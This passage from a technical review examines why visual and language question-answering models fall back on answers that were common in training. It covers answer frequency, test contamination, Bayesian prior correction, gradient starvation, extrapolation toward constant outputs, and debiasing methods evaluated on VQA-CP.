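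| Training set (answers on the list) | Tested on VQA v2 | GQA | Visual Genome | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA v2 (3,129) | 92.9 / 72.1 | 96.7 / 50.1 | 65.1 / 39.2 | 43.6 / 19.8 |
| GQA (1,533) | 73.5 / 50.3 | 99.9 / 64.2 | 44.8 / 22.8 | 36.6 / 12.5 |
| Visual Genome (3,449) | 52.7 / 33.4 | 62.4 / 23.6 | 74.2 / 44.6 | 32.3 / 12.3 |
| VizWiz (3,112) | 79.4 / 34.4 | 82.5 / 22.8 | 40.9 / 9.1 | 86.2 / 47.1 |

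A classifier that chooses from the list of common VQA v2 answers can score at most 43.6% on VizWiz, probably in part because the list lacks the response "unanswerable". About 28% of VizWiz questions have no answer because the photograph is blurred or misses the object, whereas all VQA v2 questions are meant to be answerable. Another 21% of VizWiz questions ask about text in the image, and no list of common answers can cover everything printed on a package.

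The classifying models that Agrawal and colleagues tested scored at least 21.5 points below the ceiling set by their answer lists in every combination of datasets, so the ceiling isn't the main obstacle. The answer list from VQA v2 covers almost all of GQA, yet ALBEF scored only 50.1% on GQA after training on VQA v2, compared with 64.2% after training on GQA itself.

Removing the list also helped little. Agrawal and colleagues tested the generative version of ALBEF both writing answers freely and ranking a fixed set of candidates. The scores differed by less than 1.5 points in all 16 combinations. Being able to write any answer therefore doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate, which fits BART's result on Natural Questions.

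### What remains when both datasets share the answers

To separate missing answers from other causes of failure, Agrawal and colleagues kept only the test questions whose answers are on the answer lists of both training sets. For example, they compared a model trained on VizWiz with one trained on VQA v2 by testing both on VizWiz questions whose answers are common in both datasets. They applied the same restriction to models that generate answers, since these also rarely produce answers they seldom saw in training.

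Averaged over the 12 pairs of different datasets, the generative ALBEF's loss shrinks by about a fifth, from 29.5 to 23.2 points. The effect varies widely. When the model is trained on Visual Genome and tested on VQA v2, its gap to the in-domain model falls from 38.7 to 9.6 points, presumably because the restriction removes yes/no questions, which Visual Genome lacks. When it is trained on VQA v2 and tested on VizWiz, the gap falls only from 27.3 to 23.9 points. In one case, training on VizWiz and testing on Visual Genome, the gap grows from 35.4 to 45.1 points.

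An answer that appears in both training sets can still be much rarer in one than in the other. Agrawal and colleagues checked whether accuracy fell most for the answers that had become rarer. For the generative version of ALBEF, the rank correlation was positive for all 12 dataset pairs but ranged from 0.13 to 0.55. Answer frequency therefore explains part of the remaining loss, but much of it is still unexplained.

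The way questions are phrased is another cause. GQA usually asks "What animal" or "What kind of animal", while Visual Genome has questions such as "Who is holding the Frisbee?". A classifying version of ViLBERT, another pretrained model, was trained on GQA and tested on both datasets. Its accuracy was 47 points lower on Visual Genome than on GQA for questions with the answer "dog" and 43 points lower for "cat", even though it had seen both answers, and presumably both animals, in training.

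The images may matter even more. In *CrossVQA*, Akula, Changpinyo and colleagues (2021) trained a model to write questions and answers for any image in the style of either VQA v2 or VizWiz, and had people check the results. ViLBERT, trained on VQA v2, scored 62.5% when both the images and the question style matched its training data, 57.8% when only the style changed to that of VizWiz, and 26.6% when only the images did. The last score is less reliable, because only about half of the answers generated for VizWiz images in the VQA v2 style were correct and annotators had to supply the rest. Still, accuracy fell about 36 points when the images changed and only 5 when the style did, which is a strong reason not to attribute the drop between two VQA datasets to unseen answers.

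Models that generate answers usually lose less accuracy than classifiers. The generative version of ALBEF lost 22.5 points between VQA v2 and VQA-CP, where the common answers change, while the classifier version lost 25.1. This advantage seems to depend on pretraining with images and captions. Without it, the generative version lost slightly more than the classifier, 24.8 points against 23.9.

These comparisons also understate how often models are right, because the usual scoring requires an exact text match. A model that answers "helmet" gets no credit if the reference answer is "helmets", and "table" doesn't match "on table". A model trained on the same dataset learns the expected form, but a model trained on another dataset has had no chance to learn it. Agrawal and colleagues had five people judge each answer from the two versions of ViLBERT and accepted it if at least four called it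 correct. Accuracy rose by up to 33.5 points. On most test sets it rose more for models trained on a different dataset, and on all of them it rose more for the generating version, whose answers are longer and more varied. The generating version had usually scored below the classifier under the usual scoring, but it scored higher on every test set when people judged the answers. Models still did worse on datasets they weren't trained on, though the gap was smaller.

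### When almost every answer has occurred somewhere

A large language model learns from so much web text that a short answer such as "Florence" has almost certainly appeared in it, so few answers are strictly unseen. However, some answers are connected to the subject of the question much less often than others. For these models, the relevant measure is therefore how often the text states the fact, rather than whether it contains the answer.

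In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these are the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. To find them, they ran a program over 2.1 terabytes of training text that identified the people, places and things in each document. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of TriviaQA questions right when there were around 10 such documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000.

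When a question's subject and answer occurred together in fewer than five documents, accuracy no longer depended on how often the answer occurred by itself. For example, training on many documents about Florence doesn't help a model identify it as an obscure poet's birthplace unless some text connects the two.

Kandpal and colleagues found that people who could read the relevant Wikipedia page did best on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. They also tested the effect of frequency directly by training a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, the second time without any of the documents that connected the subjects and answers of a sample of TriviaQA questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on the questions that had originally had many such documents, and was poor both times on those that had had few.

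The count of matching documents is rough, since only a third of the 300 documents checked contained enough information to answer the question. Kandpal and colleagues also discarded questions with no matching document because they suspected an error in identifying the names. Their curve therefore starts with rare facts and leaves out facts that never appeared in training.

Later models know more, but frequency still matters. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. An automated service checked whether each reference existed, and a language model judged whether it was relevant. For 16 open models, they described the average quality q, on a scale from 0 to 1, by

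log(q / (1 − q)) = 1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S + c

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and c is a constant. According to this equation, making a model ten times larger improves its recall as much as choosing a topic with over a thousand times as many works. The two quantities together explain 60% of the variation.

The largest model in the study, DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. Smith and colleagues estimate that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to score 0.90 on the rarer topic, but this extrapolates far beyond the data. The number of works is only a proxy for how often a fact appeared in training.

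*LMEnt* (2025) reports on a one-billion-parameter model whose training text researchers can inspect. The model was better at recalling facts that appeared more often in that text, but frequency alone didn't determine which facts it learned or forgot. The point in training when a fact first appeared may also matter.

A model cannot work out some facts unless it saw them in training. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses birthdays as an example. If a person's birthday is missing from training, other people's birthdays give no clue to it, and a model that guesses a date is almost certain to be wrong, since 364 of the 365 dates are false.

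Researchers can estimate how many answers the training data lacks with a statistical method that I. J. Good published in 1953. The method uses the share of items that occur exactly once in a sample to estimate how much the sample misses. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text occur exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model, one that has only learned to predict text, to give false answers for at least 20% of birthdays. This lower bound holds even if the training text contains no errors, as long as the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in the text. A model could avoid the errors by always replying that it doesn't know, but it would then predict the text poorly.

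Models often make up an answer when the correct one never appeared in training. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that they respond to questions about nonexistent concepts much as they do to questions about rare ones, so a fluent answer is no evidence that the fact appeared in training.

### Test questions in the training text

Web text may contain the test itself as well as the facts it asks about. *Test of Time* (2025) lists exact copies, near-duplicates and content derived from test questions as forms of this contamination. Lewis and colleagues found near-duplicate questions within a single dataset that anyone can search, but outsiders can't search the training data of most current models.

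Researchers can sometimes get a model to reveal test questions it saw in training. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gave four public base models some solved examples and one test question, and let them keep writing after the answer. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test. The paper counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full, with its answer and any options, ignoring only differences in capitals and spacing.

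ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a recent model from Baidu, reproduced 85.4% of the questions in OpenBookQA, a multiple-choice test, and 80.1% of those in GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. The other three models reproduced none of OpenBookQA and at most 5.1% of GSM8K. No model reproduced more than 0.3% of TriviaQA. This low rate suggests that the models memorized few exact copies of TriviaQA's questions, but it doesn't rule out exposure to paraphrases, and the questions originally came from public websites.

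The researchers then recalculated each score with every leaked question marked wrong. Over 20 tests, ERNIE's average fell from 85.2% to 68.6% and its rank from first to last, while the other models lost between 1.3 and 5.0 points. The drops measure how much credit came from leaked questions, not how the model would have done without the leak. On OpenBookQA, ERNIE's score fell from 98.6% to 14.2%, but only 14.6% of the questions could still earn credit. It therefore got about 97% of the remaining questions right, close to its original score. Either it could answer this kind of question anyway, or it had also seen the questions that it didn't reproduce. On GSM8K, by the same calculation, it got about 86% of the remaining questions and 92% of the leaked ones right.

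### Facts newer than the training data

Questions about events after a model's training data ended avoid most of these problems, because neither the fact nor the question can have been in the data. For a model trained on the web, they are the closest thing to questions with unseen answers.

In *LiveNewsBench*, Zhang, McKeown and Muresan (2026) had a language model write questions that each required information from several news articles about the same event. Without internet access, nine models scored between 3.5% and 21.5% on 200 human-checked questions about events in November and December 2025. Older tests of current knowledge are less strict. On FreshQA, whose questions stay the same while some of the answers change, seven of these models got 55–74% right without searching.

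Zhang and colleagues read the correct answers and found that models had sometimes inferred them from general knowledge, so even a score of 21.5% doesn't mean that the newer facts had leaked. Asked which American agency had struck a dock in Venezuela, several models correctly guessed the CIA because of its history of covert operations. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) reports a similar score on facts that changed after February 2026, such as which club a footballer plays for. There, GPT-5.6 Luna answered 24 of 103 open questions correctly without searching. But in *Look It Up* (2025), every model scored zero on questions about recent events when it couldn't search, so the share that a model can guess depends heavily on the questions.

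Multiple-choice questions make guessing much easier. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial models on news from two days in November 2025. Each question had four possible answers and an option to say that there wasn't enough information. Without search, the models scored 19–39%, compared with about 99% on widely known facts. But they declined to answer 43–77% of the news questions, and when they did answer, they were right 69–79% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. The options or the wording must often have pointed to the right answer, unless the news was foreseeable when the models were trained.

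Search makes up for most of the missing knowledge in the best systems. DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking's accuracy on LiveNewsBench rose from 10.0% to 84.5% when Zhang and colleagues allowed it five searches and five page visits, and GPT-5.2 reached 90.0% with OpenAI's own search service. Kandpal and colleagues had earlier found that retrieved text also helps with rare facts. When the prompt included three paragraphs from Wikipedia, their models no longer did worse on the questions with the fewest relevant training documents.

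Search can raise or lower a model's accuracy, depending on the tool. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), GPT-5.4 scored 48.6% without search and 70.1% with OpenAI's search tool, but 41.0% and 36.1% with two other search tools. A model may also fail to use a correct answer in its prompt. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) compares 31 models on prompts that contradict something they learned in training, such as the capital of a country. Models tended to give the memorised answer more often when they were larger or when the subject was frequently mentioned, although rewording the question could change this considerably. Frequent mentions that help a model recall a fact from memory can therefore also make it less likely to use an updated answer in its prompt.

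## Why do models fall back on the answers that were common in training?

Models fall back on common answers partly because those answers are a sensible choice given the training data. Even a model that has learned everything it can from the data leans toward them when the picture or text leaves some doubt, and this lowers accuracy only when the answer frequencies change. Two other causes make the problem worse. Models often learn easy patterns in the question first, which weakens the signal for learning from the picture. And when an input is unlike anything in training, a network's output tends to drift toward a constant guess.

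### What an ideal model would answer

Bayes' rule shows how much weight the answer prior should have. For a question of type t about an image v, it gives

P(a | v, t) = P(a | t) × P(v | a, t) / P(v | t)

Here P(a | t) is the answer prior. P(v | a, t) is the probability of this image if a is the correct answer, so it measures how strongly the image supports a. The denominator is the same for every answer, so an answer's probability is proportional to its training frequency times the evidence for it.

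Suppose 80% of the plates in training are white and 20% are black. A dark photograph shows a plate, and photographs like it are three times as likely if the plate is black. Multiplying each colour's share by its relative likelihood gives 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 for black and 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 for white. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.43 for black and 0.57 for white, so the model answers "white" even though the photograph is evidence for black.

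About 57 of every 100 training plates that look like this are white, so cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives white a probability of about 0.57 and black about 0.43. The average loss on these plates is 0.68 for a model that gives black 0.43, and 1.50 for one that gives black 0.92.

Now suppose the test reverses the frequencies, so that 80% of the plates are black. The products for the same photograph become 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and the right probability for black is 0.92. The model still gives black a probability of 0.43 and answers "white", which is now wrong for 92% of such plates. Its ability to recognise colours has not changed. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker point out in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* that even an optimal model stops being optimal when the frequencies change.

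A clear image can outweigh the prior. If 80% of the plates in training were white, the model answers "black" once the evidence from the image favours black by more than 4 to 1. At 1,000 to 1, it gives black a probability of 0.996, and the prior hardly matters. But if only one plate in a thousand was black, the same evidence would barely be enough. This helps explain why models lose so much more accuracy on VQA-CP than on GQA-OOD, where the tested answers were less rare in training.

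An ideal model should therefore lose accuracy on moderately rare answers mainly when it gets weak evidence from the image. This fits Kervadec and colleagues' finding that the accuracy gap between rare and common answers almost disappeared when a model received a correct list of the objects. The CounterCount results fit less well, because the models often gave the usual number even though people had little trouble with the altered images. The models either extracted only weak evidence from a clear image or gave the evidence too little weight.

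### Correcting the answers when the frequencies change

If only the frequencies change, one can correct a model's probabilities without training it again. Saerens and colleagues make the usual label-shift assumption that the evidence for each answer stays the same. Applying Bayes' rule to both datasets then gives

P′(a | v, t) = k × P(a | v, t) × P′(a | t) / P(a | t)

where k makes the probabilities add up to 1. For the dark photograph, black gets 0.43 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.71 and white gets 0.57 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.14. Black's share of the total is 0.92, as it should be.

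The first section used the same ratio to weight training examples. *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment* (Menon, Jayasumana et al., 2020) explains why such weights often do little for large networks. A network that fits its training data perfectly has a loss of almost zero on every example, and multiplying that loss by a weight leaves it almost zero.

Instead, they adjust the model's logits, the scores that it converts into probabilities. They subtract the logarithm of each answer's training frequency from its logit. In the example, this moves black's logit from 0.29 below white's to 1.10 above it. That is the natural logarithm of 3, so only the evidence from the image remains. This correction is right for a test in which all answers are equally common. One can also add the logarithm to the logits during training and leave it out at test time, much as Ko and colleagues did with their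 term for the first sentence.

Both forms of the correction need accurate probabilities, which neural networks often don't provide. Menon and colleagues therefore multiply the logarithm by a factor that can be tuned on held-out data. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) argues that the prior a network has effectively learned can differ from the answer frequencies in its training data, so it's better to estimate that prior from the network's own predictions.

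The frequencies of answers in the test data are usually unknown. Lipton and colleagues estimate them from test inputs without answers, using the model's errors on held-out training data. Suppose the model answers "white" for 90% of white plates and 30% of black plates in the held-out data. If it answers "white" for 42% of the new photographs and w is the true share of white plates, then 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.42, so w is 0.2. The method fails if the model answers "white" equally often for white and black plates, because every value of w would give the same share of "white" answers.

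Saerens and colleagues estimate how common each class is in the test data. They start with the training frequencies, correct the model's probabilities for all test inputs, take the average as a new estimate of the frequencies, and repeat. They tried this on artificial data with a small network trained on two equally common classes. When one class made up 10% of the test data, the method estimated its share at 14.7%, and accuracy rose from 90.1% to 93.6%. With the true frequencies, accuracy would have been 94.0%. The gain is small, probably because the evidence in most cases was strong enough that the prior didn't matter.

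The assumption about the evidence is a strong requirement for question answering. Lipton and colleagues consider it reasonable when the answer causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. A plate's colour determines how the plate looks in a photograph, but if the test photographs come from another source, white plates may look different too, and correcting the frequencies doesn't help with that. Factual questions don't fit the assumption well either, since Florence is Dante's birthplace however often "Florence" is the answer to other questions.

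Like the weights, the correction fails for an unseen answer, such as "green" for a plate, because the answer's training frequency is zero. Replacing the zero with a tiny number doesn't help, because every training plate pushed the probability of "green" down and none showed what a plate looks like when "green" is correct. The small probability that the model still gives to "green" therefore carries little information about the image, and multiplying it by a large number mostly magnifies noise.

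### Why the picture is under-used

Bayes' rule describes a model that uses the image as well as possible, but training doesn't always produce one. A model may instead learn a shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts training answers without the reasoning the question calls for, such as answering "white" to every question about a plate. The shortcut lowers the model's loss, so the remaining errors provide less of a signal for learning anything else.

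Learning which answer is common can greatly weaken the signal for learning from the image. With two possible answers, each training example pushes the model's logits with a strength of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct answer. At the start of training, p is 0.5, so 100 questions about the colour of plates push with a total strength of 50. Once the model has learned that 80% of the plates are white, the total is 80 × 0.2 + 20 × 0.8 = 32. If 98% are white, it is 98 × 0.02 + 2 × 0.98, or about 4. Using the image would still improve the predictions, but the signal for learning to do so is less than a tenth as strong as at the start. Half of that signal comes from the two plates that aren't white, and a large network might memorise those.

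This effect is called gradient starvation, after the gradient, which determines the direction and strength of the push in each training step. The term comes from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), which found that networks learn less frequent features more slowly because of frequent ones. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) illustrates the effect with a network that had to separate two groups of points in a plane. When no straight line could separate the groups, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position and learned a curved boundary. When the points were shifted slightly to open a narrow gap between the groups, the horizontal position alone was enough to separate them, and the network ignored the vertical position. It still did so with longer training, a different optimiser and several standard methods against overfitting.

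The paper also proves that, when two features are coupled in training, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof only covers two classes, two features, and networks so wide that their output is almost a linear function of their parameters. Ignoring weaker features can also help by preventing overfitting if the dominant feature is just as reliable in the test, as it is in a random split.

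Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*, studied the same problem in networks with two kinds of input. They hypothesised that such a network relies on the input it learns from fastest and doesn't learn properly from the other. To test this, they cut the connection between the two halves of a network and measured how much of its accuracy each half lost. In a network that recognised hand gestures from colour video and depth measurements, the colour half lost 63% of its accuracy without the depth information, while the depth half lost only 1% without the colour.

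They then changed the training procedure so that the network learned from both inputs at a more even pace. This improved accuracy on three datasets, which is better evidence for their explanation than the imbalance alone. None of the three datasets involves questions, but Wu and colleagues cite earlier studies that found models ignoring the image in visual question answering.

The VQA-CP results suggest that the effect varies with the type of question. The image hardly helped MCB with number questions but helped it a great deal with others, such as those about colours and objects. Counting is presumably slower to learn than recognising a colour, so the prior would have had more time to reduce the training signal for it. But current models learn from far more than question-answering data, and Wang and colleagues found that a few worked examples often brought out counting abilities that a model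 hadn't been using. In those cases, the model had already learned to count, so gradient starvation in its strict form can't be the whole explanation.

### What happens when the input is unfamiliar

A very blurred or noisy image raises a different problem, because nothing in training determined what the model should do with it. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, a network's outputs usually move toward what they call the optimal constant solution. This is the output that would give the lowest average training loss if the network had to give the same output for every input. With cross-entropy loss, it is the answer prior, which in the example would be 0.8 for white and 0.2 for black.

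Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, including photographs of objects, faces and skin lesions as well as Amazon reviews. Some test inputs had added noise or blur, for example, and others were sketches instead of photographs. To measure how much a test set differed from the training data, they trained a simple classifier to tell the two apart. The more the test set differed, the closer the outputs were to the optimal constant solution. This held for three loss functions and for both image and text networks.

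Some of the classification results could show networks either falling back on the prior or simply becoming less confident. In CIFAR-10, for example, the ten classes are equally common, so the two look the same. But Kang and colleagues also trained networks to predict a mean and a spread, and for strange inputs the predicted spread grew toward its best constant value. If all outputs were simply getting smaller, the spread should have shrunk.

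The proposed explanation is that a network's bias terms dominate its output when an input is unlike the training data. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and adds bias terms, which don't depend on the input. After training, the matrices respond strongly only to the kinds of features that training inputs have. An unfamiliar input's features fit the matrices less well, so the products shrink from layer to layer while the bias terms stay the same. When Kang and colleagues set the features in a late layer to zero, leaving only the bias terms, the output was close to the optimal constant solution.

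In the plate example, suppose the bias terms alone give black a probability of 0.2, its training frequency, and the features of a clear black plate raise black's logit by 3 relative to white's. The model then gives black a probability of 0.83. If noise reduces the features' contribution from 3 to 0.6, the probability falls to 0.31, and it approaches 0.2 as the contribution disappears. Under Bayes' rule, the probability would also move toward the training frequency as an image contained less information, although the network never learned from such images.

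Later work supports parts of this mechanism. In *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025), features in networks for graph data became steadily smaller as the researchers randomly deleted and added more connections in the graphs. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves, under certain assumptions, that models for tables of data make the same prediction for all inputs far enough from the training data. Neither result shows that the constant prediction matches the answer prior. Kang and colleagues partly prove that it does for a simplified network with two classes. The bias in that network depends only on the training examples that are hardest for it to separate, and it matches the prior if the two classes are as common among these examples as in the whole training set.

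Some unusual inputs do not move a model's outputs toward the constant. Adversarial images, which are slightly altered to cause errors, produced larger features than normal images and moved the outputs further from the constant. Networks that estimated people's ages from photographs behaved as predicted when the images were blurred, but speckled noise raised the estimates, possibly because the uneven texture resembled wrinkles. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) describes a similar error, in which fog pushed many predictions toward "geyser". A strange input can therefore lead a model to an answer that the input resembles, whether or not that answer was common in training.

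Whether a model falls back on a common answer also depends on the type of output. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compute x² from examples between −3 and 3. Beyond 3, a typical network continues in a nearly straight line, giving about 27 for x = 6 instead of 36, and the error grows without limit. They expect a constant only where something keeps the output within bounds, such as a classifier turning its logits into probabilities. In *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved that, in infinitely wide networks, a single layer that rescales the features to a standard size keeps the output bounded. Most question-answering models have such layers and also turn their logits into probabilities. But Rocha and colleagues note that a plausible constant arouses less suspicion than an absurd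 number. For example, "white" is a plausible answer to any question about the colour of a plate.

These experiments don't directly explain the losses on VQA-CP. Kang and colleagues assume that the inputs change while the answer frequencies stay about the same, because their measure of distance, an average over the test set, would otherwise be misleading. In VQA-CP, the images are ordinary but the answer frequencies change. If both the inputs and the frequencies change, the losses add up. A model that can't interpret the images and always answers "white" gives the right answer for about 80% of the plates when the frequencies are the same as in training, and about 20% when they are reversed.

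The loss function determines which response a model falls back on, so it doesn't have to be an answer that was common in training. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict a reward for each of the ten classes in CIFAR-10 and for declining to answer. A correct class earned 1 point, a wrong one −4, and declining 0. Always choosing the same class earns −3.5 points on average, so declining is the best choice if the response must be the same for every image. As the images became noisier, the network declined more often. An ordinary classifier could also decline but almost never did, because its target in training was always the correct class.

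### What language models fall back on

Language models usually learn in two stages. Pretraining on web text comes first, followed by fine-tuning on examples of the desired answers. Three of the same researchers later looked for the constant that such a model falls back on when a question goes beyond what it learned in pretraining. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that it depends on the fine-tuning examples that were themselves unfamiliar. When a fine-tuning question concerns a fact that the model already knows, it can learn to connect the question to the answer. When it doesn't know the fact, it can most easily reduce the loss by learning what answers to such questions tend to look like. Kang and colleagues call the result a "blind guess":

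P_unf = the distribution P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ)

The sum runs over only the unfamiliar fine-tuning examples, L is the loss, and sᵢ is the target answer or reward for example i. With ordinary fine-tuning, P_unf is how often each answer occurs among these examples.

They tested this with Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with options A to D. A question counted as unfamiliar if the model gave the correct option a low probability before fine-tuning. In one version of the fine-tuning data, all four letters were equally common. In the other, the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C, while the answers to familiar questions were still evenly spread. Both fine-tuned models favoured the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50%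 each for B and C. The overall answer prior can't explain the second result, because the familiar examples had the same distribution in both versions.

In a second experiment, Kang and colleagues used TriviaQA and labelled the unfamiliar fine-tuning questions "I don't know". The model then gave this reply more often as test questions became less familiar, whereas a model trained only on correct answers made up more wrong ones. A third model was trained with the same number of "I don't know" labels, but assigned regardless of familiarity, and it gave the reply about equally often for familiar and unfamiliar questions. The first model's tendency to say "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions therefore depended on which questions had the label, not on the number of labels.

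Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's answers instead of showing it the right ones, had a similar effect. On MMLU, a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3, so a random guess among four options lost 1.75 points on average. The model guessed on unfamiliar questions when declining to answer also lost 3 points, but declined when there was no penalty for doing so.

These experiments used one fairly small model from 2023, and developers now fine-tune models in more stages and on more varied data. Later studies confirm that unfamiliar examples cause errors, but they don't test whether the wrong answers follow the predicted distribution. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that a model trained on synthetic biographies gave wrong details about people who weren't in its training data. It was often confident in these answers, though less so than in its answers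 about people who were in the data.

Fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts can also make a model worse at recalling facts it learned earlier. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) fine-tuned a model on a mixture of facts it could already recall and facts it couldn't. The model's accuracy on other facts it could already recall, which weren't in the fine-tuning data, rose to 93% and then fell by about 15 points as it learned the new facts. Accuracy stayed stable when the unfamiliar facts were left out. The drop affected facts the model had been able to recall, so learning to guess blindly on unfamiliar questions doesn't fully explain it.

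## Do methods that counter answer frequencies improve understanding, or only the test score?

Most methods developed on VQA-CP mainly improve the test score. Some have raised accuracy by more than 20 points, but most of the gain comes from yes/no and number questions, where a program that doesn't use the image does almost as well. On the remaining questions, such as those about colours and objects, the gains are rarely more than about five points, and some come with lower in-domain accuracy. The best evidence of real improvement is for methods that change the training examples.

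### How the methods work

The simplest remedy is to change the data so that guessing from the question alone works less often. VQA v2 does this by pairing images that have different answers to the same question, such as "yes" for one image and "no" for the other when the question is "Is there a dog?" Collecting such pairs takes a lot of human work, and VQA-CP undoes much of the balance because it can put one image of a pair in the training set and the other in the test set.

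Agrawal and colleagues tried a different architecture, called GVQA. One part of the model recognises objects and properties in the image, while another predicts the kind of answer from the question, such as a colour. The model then chooses among the colours it has recognised. Since the question determines only the kind of answer, the model has little chance to learn that plates are usually white. A separate branch answers yes/no questions by checking whether the image contains what the question mentions.

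Later methods keep the architecture and change the training. Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee (2018), in *Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization*, trained a question-only network as an opponent. A VQA model has an encoder that turns the question into a list of numbers, and the opponent tries to predict the answer from these numbers alone. Training adjusts the encoder so that the opponent fails:

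min (VQA model) max (opponent) L_VQA − λ L_Q

Here L_VQA is the loss of the VQA model, L_Q is the loss of the opponent, and λ sets the balance between them. The opponent learns to lower L_Q, while the encoder learns to raise it and keep L_VQA low. If λ is too large, the encoder discards even the information that the answer to a "what color" question should be a colour. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards the VQA model for being more certain of its answers with the image than the opponent is without it. With both terms, a question-only network's accuracy on the training questions fell from 24.84% to 13.85%, so the encoder lost information about the common answers.

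Cadene, Dancette and colleagues (2019), in *RUBi*, use a question-only network to change how much the model learns from each example. During training, they multiply the model's score for each answer by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on the question:

f′(v, q) = f(v, q) × σ(n(q))

The scores f(v, q) come from the VQA model, n(q) is the output of the question-only network, and σ converts that output to a number between 0 and 1. Cadene and colleagues use the example of a question about the colour of a banana. If the banana is yellow, the multiplication raises the probability of "yellow" from 0.80 to 0.94 and lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06. If it is green, the loss rises from 0.69 to 1.20. The model therefore learns less from yellow bananas and more from green ones, which should help against gradient starvation. After training, they remove the question-only network.

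Learned-Mixin, which Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) introduced in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, starts with a model that knows only the bias. For VQA-CP, this model receives just the question type, so its output b is close to the answer prior P(a | t). The main model's output p then enters the training loss only in combination with b:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities, and g(x) is a weight that the model learns for each example. At test time, the main model answers without b, so if g(x) is 1, this is the correction that Menon and colleagues describe. But the model can also learn to set g(x) to zero and ignore b. A second version, Learned-Mixin +H, discourages this with the penalty

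R = w H(softmax(g(x) log b))

where w is the strength of the penalty and H is the entropy, which is highest when all answers have the same probability, as they do when g(x) is zero.

Gokhale, Banerjee and colleagues (2020), in *MUTANT*, create new training examples by altering existing ones so that the answer usually changes. Their program removes objects from photographs and fills in the gaps, or inverts an object's colours. In questions, it adds a word such as "not", replaces a word or masks one. If it removes one of three people from a photograph, the answer to "How many people are there?" changes from "three" to "two". It produced about 1.5 altered examples for each original. Gokhale and colleagues train on each original together with its altered version, using an additional loss:

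L = |cos(z, z′) − cos(ẑ, ẑ′)|

The vectors z and z′ represent the correct answers to the two versions, ẑ and ẑ′ represent the model's answers, and cos measures how similar two vectors are. The loss is zero when the model's two answers are as similar to each other as the correct ones are. Another component teaches the model which answers are possible for a question type, such as all numbers for "how many".

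A more recent method, *QIRL* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), also generates new images, but these are meant to be unrelated to the question. A program describes the original image in words, changes the description, and generates a new image from it. The model then learns to give the original answer a low probability for the new image.

The table shows accuracy on VQA-CP v2 in per cent, first for the base network alone and then with each method added. BUTD, which appeared in the GQA-OOD experiments, gives more weight to the image regions that matter for the question. S-MRL is a simpler network that Cadene and colleagues designed. The MUTANT row comes from a comparison by Xu and colleagues.

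| Method (base network) | All questions | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GVQA (SAN) | 24.96 → 31.30 | 38.35 → 57.99 | 11.14 → 13.68 | 21.74 → 22.14 |
| Question-only opponent (SAN) | 24.96 → 33.29 | 38.35 → 56.65 | 11.14 → 15.22 | 21.74 → 26.02 |
| Question-only opponent (BUTD) | 39.74 → 41.17 | 42.27 → 65.49 | 11.93 → 15.48 | 46.05 → 35.48 |
| RUBi (S-MRL) | 38.46 → 47.11 | 42.85 → 68.65 | 12.81 → 20.28 | 43.20 → 43.18 |
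| Learned-Mixin +H (BUTD) | 39.74 → 52.01 | 42.27 → 72.58 | 11.93 → 31.12 | 46.05 → 46.97 |
| MUTANT (BUTD) | 39.74 → 61.72 | 42.27 → 88.90 | 11.93 → 49.68 | 46.05 → 50.78 |
| QIRL (BUTD) | 39.74 → 61.73 | 42.27 → 88.91 | 11.93 → 51.60 | 46.05 → 51.44 |

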